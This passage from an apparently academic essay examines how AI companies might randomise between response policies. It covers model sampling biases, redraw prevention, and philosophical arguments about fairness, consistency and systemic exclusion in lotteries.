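Pairwise calibration also doesn't determine how often each response comes first. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among responses a, b and c. Half may rank them a-b-c and half c-b-a, so that nobody ranks b first. Or half may rank them b-a-c and half c-a-b, so that half the annotators rank b first. An ensemble that reproduces either set of rankings is perfectly calibrated, but a random draw would never select b with the first ensemble and would select it half the time with the second.

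Maximal lotteries avoid this problem because they depend only on pairwise vote shares. A company could have the reward models vote on a short list of responses, calculate the maximal lottery from the votes, and draw a response from it. The reward models would then stand in for annotators on prompts that nobody has rated.

### Why the model shouldn't toss the coin itself

Language models are bad at picking from written instructions with stated probabilities, although asking them to do so would be the easiest way to set up a lottery. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions by asking each model for one number in 1,000 separate requests per distribution and checking whether the results fitted. Ten models failed on every distribution. The other passed only on a weighted coin that should give 1 with probability 0.7.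 On that coin, eight models missed the correct share by 27 to 32 percentage points, as would happen if they gave the likelier answer nearly every time.

The models did somewhat better when they produced all 1,000 numbers in one response, where they could adjust to what they had already written. In this setup, the best model passed on 40% of the distributions and the median model on 7%. An AI system that serves separate users can't adjust this way, because it handles each request without access to the others.

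The problem also affects ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 55% of the correct answers at C and less than 5% at A.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, without reasoning first. In the worst cases, a model picked one option 97% of the time when it should have picked it 25% of the time. The language of the prompt also mattered. For example, on text tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 in English and 0.18 in Chinese, where 1 means perfectly even choices. A company that let this model make the draw might unknowingly give its Chinese-speaking users very different odds.

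Language models are much better at judging whether samples fit a probability than at producing them. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B could usually tell whether a set of 100 computer-generated coin flips fitted a stated probability. But when the model generated the flips itself, its share of 1s missed the target by 25 percentage points on average. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes in the prompt halved this error, but the best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

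The researchers then tried a form of rejection sampling. The prompt proposes the result of a fair coin flip, and the model only decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects the result, it gets another. To produce 1s with probability 0.7, it should accept every proposed 1 and 43% of proposed 0s. Averaged over four wordings, this reduced Llama's error from about 20 percentage points to 6. It would be an odd method for a company to use, though, because software that can supply the fair coin flip could also make the whole draw.

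With the *String Seed of Thought* technique, a model needs no outside source of randomness. It first writes a string of random-looking characters and then works out its choice from the string. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports nearly ideal odds with highly capable models. But *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strings are far from random. Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters, and Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters in separate requests. Repeated strings make the draws correlated, and taking more draws can't fix that.

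Guo and colleagues instead have the model write two strings and compare them character by character. Each comparison gives a 1 if the first string's character comes later in a standard ordering and a 0 otherwise. If the model overuses some characters, it does so in both strings, so the bias largely cancels out. In 24 of 25 tests, this method came closer to the intended distribution than the single-string method or a direct request. It still relies on the two strings being independent.

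Newer models may do better than those in these studies, but a company doesn't need to wait for them. Ordinary software can draw a random number, use it to select one of the written policies, and include only that policy in the model's instructions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that applications requiring statistical guarantees need external tools. Guo and colleagues object that such tools merely hide a gap in the model's abilities. Their objection matters when judging a model's capability, but a company running a lottery only needs the odds to be right.

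The lottery works only if the model follows the policy that the software draws. Training may have made the model so likely to give one kind of answer that it does so whatever policy it receives. The company should therefore count how often each kind of answer appears, as well as how often the software selects it.

### Asking again

Users who dislike the result of a draw can ask again. If every request triggers a new draw, an option with probability 0.1 has about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten draws (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65).

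Redrawing the response does little harm when it affects only the user. Somebody who asks five times for a verdict on basic income has shown that they care about getting one, which their ranking could not show, so the system might as well provide it. But if the response affects others, redrawing gives the decision to whoever is most persistent. A member of a residents' group could regenerate the group's joint letter until it said what they wanted, and the other residents would never see the discarded versions. Companies should also not leave safety limits to chance, since people could keep asking until the system complied.

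To prevent redrawing, the company must fix one draw for each case. It can store the result or use a cryptographic function that combines a secret key with a label for the case and returns a random-looking number. The same label always gives the same number, so if the label consists of the residents' group and the subject of the letter, opening a new conversation does not change the draw.

Deciding what counts as the same case is difficult. If the label identifying a case depends on the exact wording of a request, adding a comma triggers a new draw. If the label covers a broad subject such as economic policy, one draw settles many separate questions, and a person who loses that draw loses on every question. If labels are based on user accounts, people can get a new draw by opening a second account. For shared decisions, the company can attach the draw to the group or document instead, so that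 every member who asks gets the same result.

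## Is a fair chance enough for those who lose the draw?

If a company allows only one draw per case, the people who lose must accept the result, whatever the lottery guarantees for the group. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether a fair chance of winning makes up for losing.

### Diamond's coin and Harsanyi's reply

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that social welfare must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. He assumed that individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choosing among gambles, and that society's preferences respect those of its members. Diamond objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967) with a case in which two people, A and B, want the same indivisible good and each would get a utility of 1 from it.

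| | A's expected utility | B's expected utility | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the good to A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The two policies have the same total, so Harsanyi's sum ranks them equally. Diamond thought the coin flip was better because it gives B a fair chance.

Diamond's view conflicts with an axiom called independence. Suppose society doesn't mind whether A or B gets the good. If we change only the tails result of the coin toss, so that A gets the good instead of B, independence implies that society shouldn't mind, because the new result is as good as the old one. But A now gets the good whichever way the coin lands, so the original toss is exactly as good as giving the good to A outright. Diamond accepted the axiom for a person's own choices but rejected it for social ones, where the change on tails removes B's only chance.

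In *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, Harsanyi (1974) replied that people who decide for others should be at least as rational as they would be in their own affairs. He also thought that valuing randomisation for its own sake leads to bad policy. If A would get a utility of 1 from the good and B only 0.8, tossing a coin rather than giving the good to A lowers the expected total from 1 to 0.9, and anyone who values the toss must accept some such loss. He argued that if chances do matter, birth has already served as the lottery, since everyone had an equal chance of being A or B.

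The point about policy shows that fairness means giving up some benefit, which many people would accept if the loss were small. They might toss a coin between a patient who would gain ten years of life and one who would gain nine, but few would do so if the second patient would gain only one.

### Why not toss again?

One way to represent Diamond's view is to add up the square roots of people's expected utilities. Giving the good to A scores 1, and tossing a coin for it scores √(1/2) + √(1/2), or about 1.41. But once the coin has landed in A's favour, giving A the good still scores 1, while a new toss scores 1.41. A decision-maker who reapplies this formula after every toss would therefore never stop tossing, and neither would a company that looks only at the worst case.

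In 1989 the economist Mark Machina used a story to defend valuing a coin toss. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She answers that he has had his chance.

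Machina argues that Benjamin treats the situation as though the first toss had never happened. For someone who cares about chances, giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss differs from giving it to her outright, so the mother can stop after one toss without contradicting herself. Harsanyi's supporters can accept this by counting the unfairness of an outright gift as part of the outcome. The dispute is then about how bad that unfairness is, and appeals to rationality no longer settle it.

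An AI system can give the mother's answer only if the company records who took part in each draw as well as the result. Machina's defence also implies that someone who has lost five fair draws in a row has no special claim to win the sixth, because they have already had five chances. People who find that unsatisfactory care about what people actually receive as well as about their chances.

### Fair odds and efficient odds

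Distortion compares only expected total utility, so the welfare case for lotteries does not depend on Diamond's view. The coin helps when the company doesn't know which side cares more. If the company learned that the survey and the verdict would each give 100 people a total utility of 50, it would have no welfare reason to toss the coin, although on Diamond's view it would still have a fairness reason. If the totals were 51 and 49, maximising welfare would mean always choosing the option with 51, and people who prefer the other would never get it.

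The odds can also differ from each group's share of the vote. In a 90–10 vote between two options, the lottery with the lowest distortion under unit-sum utilities selects the minority's option about 16% of the time. That figure balances two possible losses of total welfare and isn't based on what the minority deserves. A company that wants to tell the losers its lottery was fair therefore needs a separate argument.

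*Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann, 2022) sets out an answer from the philosopher John Broome. For Broome, a claim is a reason for giving a good to a particular person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a hospital can't give half to each, but it can give each an equal chance of getting it. Broome calls this "surrogate satisfaction". The chance is worth less than the kidney, but offering it to both patients treats them more equally than giving the kidney to one of them without a draw.

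The argument applies only when the good is scarce and indivisible, and when fairness matters more than producing the most benefit. If one person's claim is twice as strong as another's, Broome would give the first person twice the chance. George Sher, David Wasserman and Peter Stone disagree, holding that only exactly equal claims justify a lottery, because a lottery's purpose is to break ties.

An AI system's decisions only sometimes meet Broome's conditions. A response that affects only the user isn't scarce, since the system can give each user what they prefer. A decision that repeats for the same people is often divisible. If a class is split evenly over two ways of explaining, and a tutor can alternate between them without confusing the class, each half gets the lessons it prefers half the time. This satisfies their claims better than an even chance of getting those lessons always or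 never. Broome's argument fits best when several people must share the result of one decision, such as the wording of a joint letter.

Preferring a response may not give someone a claim to it. A resident whose home depends on the letter has a strong claim, but one who would just like a blunter tone has a weak claim at most. Rankings don't show how strong each person's claim is. A company that gives everyone equal weight in the lottery assumes that their claims are equal, much as the unit-sum assumption gives everyone the same total utility.

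When groups have equal claims, the obvious lottery is random dictatorship, which picks a group at random and adopts its favourite option. In the earlier example with 99 groups, this almost always selects an option that only one group values, even though everyone likes the remaining option nearly as much as their own favourite. A company should therefore check whether one option would satisfy nearly everyone before holding a lottery.

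### What a lost chance is worth

After the draw, the losing patient has no kidney and no remaining chance of this one. The title of Wasserman's 1996 article on the subject, *Let Them Eat Chances*, alludes to the obvious difficulty that having had a chance does not meet the patient's need for a kidney.

Johann Frick argued in 2015 that a chance of getting a good has value to a person only because the good itself does. He compares a ticket for a draw by a truly random device with a scratch card that has the same odds but an already fixed result. He sees no good reason for someone holding the ticket to refuse to swap it for the scratch card plus a little cash. He also thinks that a person who suffers a harm is typically no better off for having had some chance of escaping it.

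If Frick is right, losers gain nothing from the chance itself. But Spiekermann describes two functions of a lottery that don't depend on the chance having value to them. A lottery can show participants that the decision-maker takes their claims equally seriously. It also keeps improper motives out of the decision, because nobody can steer an unpredictable draw towards a favourite. Even a biased coin does this, provided nobody knows which way it is biased when assigning its sides to people.

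Favouritism can still influence the decision to hold a lottery. Spiekermann considers a decision-maker who can either give a good to Y or hold a lottery between Y and Z, and who might choose the lottery because they favour Z. A company would invite the same suspicion if it declared a question suitable for a lottery when its usual rule was about to select an answer it disliked. It should therefore decide which kinds of question go to a lottery before it sees how people voted.

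### "You could easily have won"

Spiekermann argues that losers are owed a reason to accept the result, and that equal odds alone are not enough. The decision-maker should also be able to tell them truthfully that they could easily have won the draw.

A coin toss passes this test, because a slightly different throw would have made the loser win without making them a different person. Suppose instead that two 50-year-olds compete for a good, and the decision-maker gives it to whoever had the lower number in a lottery for university places decades earlier. Those numbers were random, and everybody has forgotten them. But with a lower number, the loser would have studied in another city, made different friends and become a rather different person, so telling them that they could easily have won is not very convincing.

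Using the date of someone's conception would be worse. A child conceived on a different day would almost certainly have had different genes and so, in Spiekermann's view, would have been someone else, which means the actual loser could never have won. This view also counts against Harsanyi's appeal to birth as a lottery, since it implies that the person born as B never had a chance of being born as A.

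Spiekermann applies the test to a vaccine that protects a million children from a deadly virus but kills about 1,000 of them. If the deaths result from random complications, each victim could easily have survived. Suppose instead that 1,000 children have a genetic condition that makes the vaccine fatal, and there is no time to identify them. As far as anyone knows, each child still faces a risk of 1 in 1,000, but the victims never had a chance of surviving the vaccine. Frick treats the two cases alike, while Spiekermann thinks we can answer the victims honestly only if the complications are random.

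One objection is that if physics fixes every event in advance, nobody who lost a lottery could have won it. Spiekermann replies that objective chances depend on the best evidence anyone could gather. No measurement will ever predict a well-thrown coin, whereas a genetic test could identify which children would die.

On this view, several ways of running an AI lottery are doubtful:

- **Letting the model choose.** People who lose because a language model nearly always makes the same "random" choice resemble the children with the genetic condition.
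- **Using a secret key.** A cryptographic function fixes the result as soon as the key and the case label exist, so anyone who held the key could work out in advance who would lose. A fresh draw from a physical source of randomness when the case arises, with the result stored, gives losers a better answer.
- **Reusing an old draw.** If one draw has shaped the answers a user has received for years, using it to settle a new question resembles the university example. A stored number that has never affected the user is less troubling, because the same person could have had a different one.

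Spiekermann's argument is more useful for ranking lotteries than for showing that a company should hold one. If an acceptable compromise was available, a loser can reply that nobody needed to lose. But a lottery has an advantage over a majority vote, because its losers could have won without anyone wanting something different. In a 60–40 vote, the 40 could have won only if at least 11 of the others had wanted something different, and a minority that loses every such vote can't truthfully be told that it nearly won.

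### Judging before or after the draw

Someone who wants to protect the worst-off person can look at expected losses before the draw (ex ante) or actual losses after it (ex post). Suppose two neighbours, Ann and Ben, ask an AI system to write one letter to the council. If the letter is on Ann's terms, she loses nothing and Ben loses 2. If it is on Ben's terms, the losses are reversed. With a muddled compromise letter, each of them loses 1.2.

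| | Ann's expected cost | Ben's expected cost | Worst expected cost (ex ante) | Expected worst cost (ex post) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Compromise | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The coin does better on the ex ante measure. The compromise does better on the ex post measure, because somebody bears a cost of 2 whichever way the coin lands. This example adapts one in Barak and Talgam-Cohen's *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), where two people stand two units apart. In their version, the midpoint gives each person a cost of exactly 1, so it ties with a draw between the two positions on the ex ante measure. Barak and Talgam-Cohen note that the expected worst cost can never be lower than the worst expected cost.

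Repeating the draw can change which option is better ex post. If Ann and Ben need 20 letters and toss a coin for each, whoever loses more often will lose about 11.8 tosses on average, for a total disutility of about 23.5. Twenty compromise letters would give each of them a disutility of 24, so the coin is now slightly better by both measures. Taking turns is better still, with a total of 20 each.

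If each user asks only once, later draws can't make up for a bad one. When a million users each have an independent 10% chance of getting an answer that serves them badly, the company can be confident that about 100,000 of them will get one, though it can't predict who. Some philosophers therefore hold that the company should have to justify the policy to those 100,000 people, and that their good odds beforehand are not enough to justify it.

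People with equal expectations can also be almost certain to get unequal outcomes. In *Fair Division of Lotteries*, Igarashi and Oh (2026) imagine two fishers dividing three fishing grounds. Tina wants only tuna, and Sam wants only salmon. Two of the grounds each contain 5 tons of tuna and 5 tons of salmon. The third has a 1% chance of containing 1,000 tons of tuna and, independently, a 1% chance of containing 1,000 tons of salmon.

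If Tina takes both known grounds and Sam takes the unexplored one, each expects 10 tons, so neither has reason to envy the other beforehand. But the chance that neither envies the other afterwards is less than 1%, because Sam usually gets nothing. If each takes a known ground and Sam also gets the unexplored one, Tina has reason for envy beforehand, but there is a 99% chance that neither will envy the other afterwards. A company could similarly equalise users' expected benefits by giving one group a tiny chance of something extremely valuable, but that group would almost always end up with nothing.

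Ex post measures favour compromises, but compromises can reward exaggeration. Suppose people's preferred answers lie on a line from cautious to blunt, and each person's dissatisfaction is the distance between their preferred answer and the one chosen. The midpoint between the two extremes is best for the worst-off person, but the bluntest person can pull it closer by claiming to want an even blunter answer. Barak and Talgam-Cohen study strategyproof rules, which remove the incentive to lie.

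One such rule picks either extreme with equal probability. If the extremes are a distance D apart, a person who is t from one end is D − t from the other, so everyone's expected distance from the outcome is D/2. No rule can do better ex ante, since even the midpoint leaves the people at the extremes D/2 away. After the draw, however, somebody is always D away. If rules are judged ex post, by the expected distance of whoever ends up farthest from the outcome, the best truthful rule picks the midpoint half the time and each extreme a quarter of the time. That expected distance is 1.5 times what it would be if the midpoint were always chosen.

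This advantage disappears when people differ in many respects. With many dimensions, no truthful lottery does much better for the worst-off person, by either measure, than always adopting one particular person's position, which can double the largest distance between anyone and the chosen position. People judge AI responses on tone, length, balance and much else, so a company shouldn't expect the result for a single line to apply.

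### A minimum standard for every outcome

Researchers have looked for lotteries that satisfy both views. Igarashi and Oh describe work on "best of both worlds" methods, which give each person an outcome that is fair on average and also ensure that every possible result meets some standard of fairness.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) describes how research funders combine a lottery with a minimum standard. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using partial lotteries for grants in 2013, and many other funders have followed. Most of these funders set a quality threshold and draw at random from the proposals that may reach it.

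A threshold alone can let a clearly worse proposal win. Suppose a funder has one grant and estimates that proposal A's quality is between 7 and 9, B's between 5 and 8, and C's between 3 and 6. If every proposal that might reach a threshold of 5 enters the draw, all three do. But C can't be better than A, so A's applicant has a justified complaint if C wins. Goldberg and colleagues require that whenever a proposal wins, every clearly better proposal also wins. Among the lotteries that meet this condition, their method picks the one with the best guarantee of selecting top proposals, whatever the true order within the ranges. In this example, it gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each and C no chance.

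An AI company could do something similar with candidate responses. It could give each response a range, from its lowest to its highest average rating among different groups of users. It could then remove any response that another clearly beats, or that fails a fixed standard of accuracy or safety. Every user would then get a defensible answer, even after an unlucky draw.

A standard that protects each individual is more demanding. If Ann and Ben agree that no letter may cost either of them more than 1.5, the rule excludes both one-sided letters and leaves only the compromise. On questions that divide people sharply, a strict standard may exclude every response, and the company would then have to relax the standard or decline to answer.

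### Guarantees for groups

Another approach protects groups according to their size. A lottery is in the ex ante core if no group can use its proportional share of the probability to do better. Formally, a group S of the n people can object to a lottery x if there is another lottery y such that

(|S|/n) × u_i(y) ≥ u_i(x) for everyone in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. Here u_i is person i's expected utility.

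Suppose 60 people care only about option a and 40 care only about option b. If the system always selects a, the 40 get nothing, though control of 40% of the probability would give each of them an expected utility of 0.4. If it selects a with a probability below 60%, the 60 can object. The 60–40 lottery is therefore the only one in the core. Its expected total utility is 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4 = 52, compared with 60 for always selecting a, so the guarantee lowers the total by 8.

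The lottery that maximises Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected utilities, is always in the core. In this example, the product is p^60 × (1 − p)^40, where p is the probability of a, and it is highest at p = 0.6. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so maximising it never ignores a minority completely. If a third option gave everyone a utility of 0.7, maximising Nash welfare would select that compromise with certainty, since the method doesn't favour randomness as such.

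Blair and Larson apply this to joint statements. They represent each person with a language model that reflects their opinions, and treat the probability it gives a statement as the person's utility for that statement. They compute the lottery over statements that maximises Nash welfare. In a small artificial test, no group could use its share of the probability to improve on this lottery, however polarised the simulated people were, but groups could improve on a uniform draw and on always choosing the statement with the highest total utility.

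To offer this guarantee, an AI system would need a good model of every person affected and a manageable list of possible statements. The models' probabilities would also have to measure what people value, and it's doubtful that they do, because longer statements tend to get lower probabilities whatever the person prefers. Blair and Larson suggest that everyone has implicitly agreed to a lottery in the core, but a person can have no better use for their share of the probability without having agreed to the lottery.

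Ebadian and colleagues study what a lottery can guarantee when the company has only rankings. They measure proportional fairness by asking how many times better off people would be, on average, if the lottery were replaced by a single option:

PF(x, u) = max over options a of: average over people i of u_i(a) ÷ u_i(x)

The best possible value is 1. A value of α limits how much any group can object, because no group could use its share of the probability to make all its members at least α times as well off and at least one of them more than α times as well off. It also means that no lottery has a Nash welfare (the geometric mean of people's utilities) more than α times as high.

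The measure compares each person's utility only with their own utility under another option, so rescaling someone's utilities doesn't change it. The guarantee therefore doesn't need the unit-sum assumption or comparisons between people, which removes one of the main objections to distortion.

The lottery compares worst with a given option when each person values that option and everything they rank above it equally, and values nothing else. If the lottery selects one of those options with probability q, the given option is worth 1/q times as much to that person as the lottery. Suppose the lottery selects the minority's option 25% of the time in a 90–10 vote. Switching to that option for certain could make its 10 supporters four times as well off and leave the other 90 no better off, for an average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. Switching to the majority's option gives 0.9 × (1/0.75) + 0.1 ×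 1, which is also 1.3. Any other odds would raise one of the two averages above 1.3.

| Way of deciding a 90–10 vote | Probability of the minority's option |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 10% |
| Lowest distortion (unit-sum utilities) | 16% |
| Best proportional fairness from rankings | 25% |

The 90 people in the majority could reasonably object to losing a quarter of the time. The lottery gives the minority such a large chance because the 90 might hardly care which option wins, and rankings don't show how strongly people feel. If the company knew that everyone cared only about their favourite, the core would require exactly a 90–10 split.

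Ebadian and colleagues prove that, with m options, some lottery always achieves a value of at most 2(1 + ln 2m), and that no rule can guarantee a value that grows more slowly than log m. The bound is about 6.2 for four options and 12.6 for 100. Even 6.2 is weak protection for a group, but the best lottery for a particular set of rankings often does far better. For the three people who ranked the options a-b-c, a-c-b and b-a-c in the earlier example, the best lottery selects a with probability 0.586 and b with probability 0.414, for a value of 1.47. These odds are almost the same as those with the lowest distortion, so a fair lottery can also be close to the most efficient one.

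An AI system could apply this method without modelling individuals, but it would need a fixed list of responses and full rankings from the people affected, or from a sample large enough to include the groups it wants to protect. Ebadian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for computing the lottery. The main drawback is that people may gain by misreporting their rankings. Ebadian and colleagues prove that any strategyproof rule, meaning one that removes this incentive, has a proportional fairness value of at least order √m, where m is the number of options. A company that wants such a rule therefore has to accept a weaker fairness guarantee when there are many options.

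The company could also remove responses that fail a minimum standard and then compute the proportionally fair lottery over the rest. Every possible result would meet the standard, and the lottery's odds would give groups some protection. But that protection would cover only the remaining responses, so people whose favourite was removed could object to the standard itself.

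## Is it wrong for an AI system to treat like cases differently?

Even a lottery with fair odds gives different answers to identical requests. Suppose two colleagues ask an AI system, in the same words, whether a basic income would help the economy. One gets a balanced survey of the arguments and the other gets a clear verdict, and nothing about either of them explains the difference. They could object that the system has treated like cases differently, that people can't plan around a system they can't predict, or that a system that gives both answers doesn't hold a view.

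### Two people, one request

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh notes in the abstract of a talk, *Justification, Decision Thresholds, and Randomness*, that research on fairness in machine learning mostly takes fair procedure to mean treating like cases alike. But this gives no guidance until somebody decides what makes two cases alike. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) draws on the legal scholar Peter Westen's 1982 argument that people are alike only for some purpose. For example, a tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike for the purpose of staffing a widget factory, but not a men's basketball team.

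If the system's purpose is to give each user the kind of answer they want, the two colleagues may not be alike. One may want a survey and the other a verdict, in which case the system should find out what each wants instead of choosing at random. The objection is stronger if both want a verdict and only one gets it.

Creel and Hellman distinguish two things that the principle of treating like cases alike could require. One is that the decision-maker applies its rule to everyone, which a lottery can easily satisfy. The other is that the rule gives the same result to people who are alike for its purpose. A lender's algorithm breaks this second requirement if it approves one of two equally reliable borrowers and rejects the other. Creel and Hellman argue that the lender merely has a worse algorithm than it could have. The lender has no duty to the rejected borrower to pursue its own profits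 efficiently, so a single bad decision of this kind wrongs nobody unless the lender has made a promise or the borrower has some other right at stake.

That reply is less convincing for an AI company, which tells users its system is there to help them. A user who gets the worse of two answers can complain that the company failed to give the help it offered. The lottery is therefore easiest to defend when neither answer is clearly worse for the user's purpose.

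Courts have faced a similar question. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Virginia removed a judge from office, partly because he had tossed a coin to decide where a child would spend part of Christmas. Yet Adam Samaha points out in *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009) that courts commonly assign cases to judges at random, even though the assignment can change the result. Neil Duxbury argues in *Random Justice* (1999) that when the reasons on each side are inconclusive, drawing lots may be the cheapest and most impartial way to decide. He thinks people resist it because they expect legal decisions to come from reasoning.

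Assigning cases to judges at random meets that expectation better than deciding them by coin toss, because whichever judge gets the case must still give reasons for the decision. An AI company can do the same by choosing at random only between policies that it could defend separately. There are good reasons to give a survey and good reasons to give a verdict, so the answer each colleague gets can be justified without appealing to the draw.

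### Does the same lottery mean the same treatment?

The main reply to the like-cases objection is that the system treats the colleagues alike, because it runs the same lottery for both. Creel and Hellman make the related point that when an algorithm contains some randomness, its individual outputs vary but its procedure is still reproducible if we describe it more abstractly.

Applying the same lottery to everyone isn't enough on its own to make a decision fair. If a court decided every criminal trial by tossing a coin, all defendants would face the same lottery, but the innocent ones would still have a serious complaint. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) excludes criminal justice from its proposals because a court must judge whether the accusations against each defendant are true, without comparing that defendant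 with others.

Equal chances are a reasonable substitute for equal results only when the decision-maker can't give everyone what they have a claim to, as in Broome's theory of fairness. If users ask whether two medicines are safe together, the system can give everyone the correct answer, and applying a 5% chance of a wrong answer to everyone would not make that risk any fairer. If they ask whether basic income is a good policy, the system may have to choose one default for people who disagree, and neither surveying the debate nor giving a verdict is simply incorrect.

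The same lottery also gives people different chances of getting what they want. If the system gives verdicts 60% of the time, people who want a verdict have a 60% chance of getting one, and people who want a survey have a 40% chance. Only a fair coin would equalise these chances, but it would ignore how many people are on each side. A company that sets the odds by vote share can instead claim to give people equal influence over the odds, since each of 100 people adds one percentage point to the probability of the option they prefer. It should not describe this as an equal chance of winning.

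Someone who loses a lottery may still feel that anyone who denies them something important should have a reason. Creel and Hellman answer that a decision-maker can have a good reason for holding a lottery, such as a belief that it is the fairest method. That reason explains why there was a lottery, but it doesn't explain why this particular person lost.

### Planning around an unpredictable system

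Creel and Hellman accept that people have an interest in being able to plan, but they don't think this gives everyone a right to predictable decisions. Someone who relied on an announcement may have such a right. For example, an employer who lists the qualifications for a job may owe it to applicants to judge them by that list, because they chose to spend time on this application instead of another. But Creel and Hellman are unsure even about this. If the employer discovers during the interviews that the job requires different skills and hires someone else, she doesn't seem to have wronged the candidates.

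AI companies invite more reliance than job advertisers do, because other businesses build products on their models. Suppose a model gives an unusual response to 10% of requests of a certain type. A software developer who tests 20 such requests has a 12% chance of never seeing the unusual response (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), and may then sell a product that fails on one in ten of these requests. The AI company could reduce this risk by publishing which behaviours vary and with what odds. It could also let developers turn off the lottery and choose the behaviour themselves.

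Ordinary users face less uncertainty if the system makes one random draw per user and topic, because each of the two colleagues can rely on getting the same kind of answer next week.

### Giving two answers to one question

If a friend recommended a basic income on Monday and opposed it on Tuesday, without having learned anything new, we would conclude that the friend had no settled opinion and give little weight to either answer. Users of an AI system may be unable to detect such an inconsistency, because each of them may see only one of the answers.

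In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked an early version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these arguments and asked them to judge a dilemma of this kind. People's judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. Since each participant saw advice on only one side, the experiment doesn't show whether people stop trusting a system when they notice that it contradicts itself.

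A lottery over moral verdicts would push some users one way and some the other, for no reason connected with the question. A fixed verdict would push everyone in the same direction, which is worse if the verdict is mistaken. A company can avoid both problems by keeping the system's assessment the same and varying only how much of it the system volunteers. Some users would get a survey of the evidence on each side, and others would also be told which side the system finds stronger. Two users who compared their answers might then find that one went further than the other, but not that the two conflicted.

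Developers' published rules for their models also distinguish content from presentation. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should not let the facts in its answers depend on how a user phrases an objective question, or change its stance just to agree with someone. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude can adapt its tone to the setting but should keep the same underlying values and personality. Claude should also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, so a lottery would have to operate during tests as well as in ordinary use. These rules seem compatible with a lottery between two presentations of the same assessment, but would be hard to reconcile with one between opposite conclusions.

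### When everyone uses the same system

Consistency also causes problems when many organisations rely on one system. Creel and Hellman imagine a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is silly, but the applicants she rejects can apply elsewhere unless every employer uses a program with the same rule.

Programs can pick up such rules by accident through overfitting, which means learning a pattern that exists only in the training data. For example, if the few graduates of Williams College in the data all happened to be poor employees, the program might reject every later applicant from that college. Buying programs from different companies doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because the companies may have trained them on the same data. Creel and Hellman give the example of image-recognition programs trained on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled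 pictures. Different programs rely on the same background textures and make the same mistakes, such as identifying a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion.

Creel and Hellman call the result systemic exclusion. In their view, an arbitrary rule doesn't wrong anyone in itself, but shutting a person out of most jobs or loans requires a justification. An arbitrary rule provides none, since it doesn't even serve the employer, while a sensible rule has some justification, but perhaps not enough to exclude the same people everywhere. Standard tests of algorithmic fairness can miss the problem, because a program can have equal error rates for, say, men and women and still misjudge the same individuals every time.

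They propose adding randomness. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and a program recommends all ten except Juan. Another program, equally accurate, recommends all ten except Alice. If every employer uses the first program, Juan never gets an interview. If each of five employers instead picks one of the two programs at random, the chance that all five reject Juan is only 1 in 32. The employers lose no accuracy, and every interview still has a reason, because a good program recommended the candidate.

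The draws must be independent for this to work. If all five employers used one shared draw, Juan would have a 50% chance of being rejected by all of them. A company that supplies an AI model to thousands of businesses could make the same mistake by using one draw for all of them.

### Weighted lotteries

Jain and colleagues turn this idea into a method for allocating scarce things such as jobs, loans and medical treatment. Each person has a score between 0 and 1 for the strength of their claim. The method fills one place at a time, and in each round a person's chance of selection is their score divided by the total score of everyone still waiting.

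If three people have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and there are two places, their chances in the first round are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Over both rounds, their chances of getting a place are 85%, 73% and 42%. The chances are proportional to the scores within each round but not overall, since the strongest claim is three times as strong as the weakest but has only about twice the chance. Jain and colleagues require less than full proportionality. They require only that a stronger claim always has a better chance and that everyone with a claim has some chance.

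To measure systemic exclusion, they count the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to two employers, each with 50 places:

| | Offers from both | One offer | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both employers use the same fixed ranking | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Each employer holds its own fair lottery | 25 | 50 | 25 |

The number of offers is 100 either way. The lotteries halve the number of people with no offer by reducing the number with two. This is a clear improvement for jobs, because a second offer is worth much less than a first.

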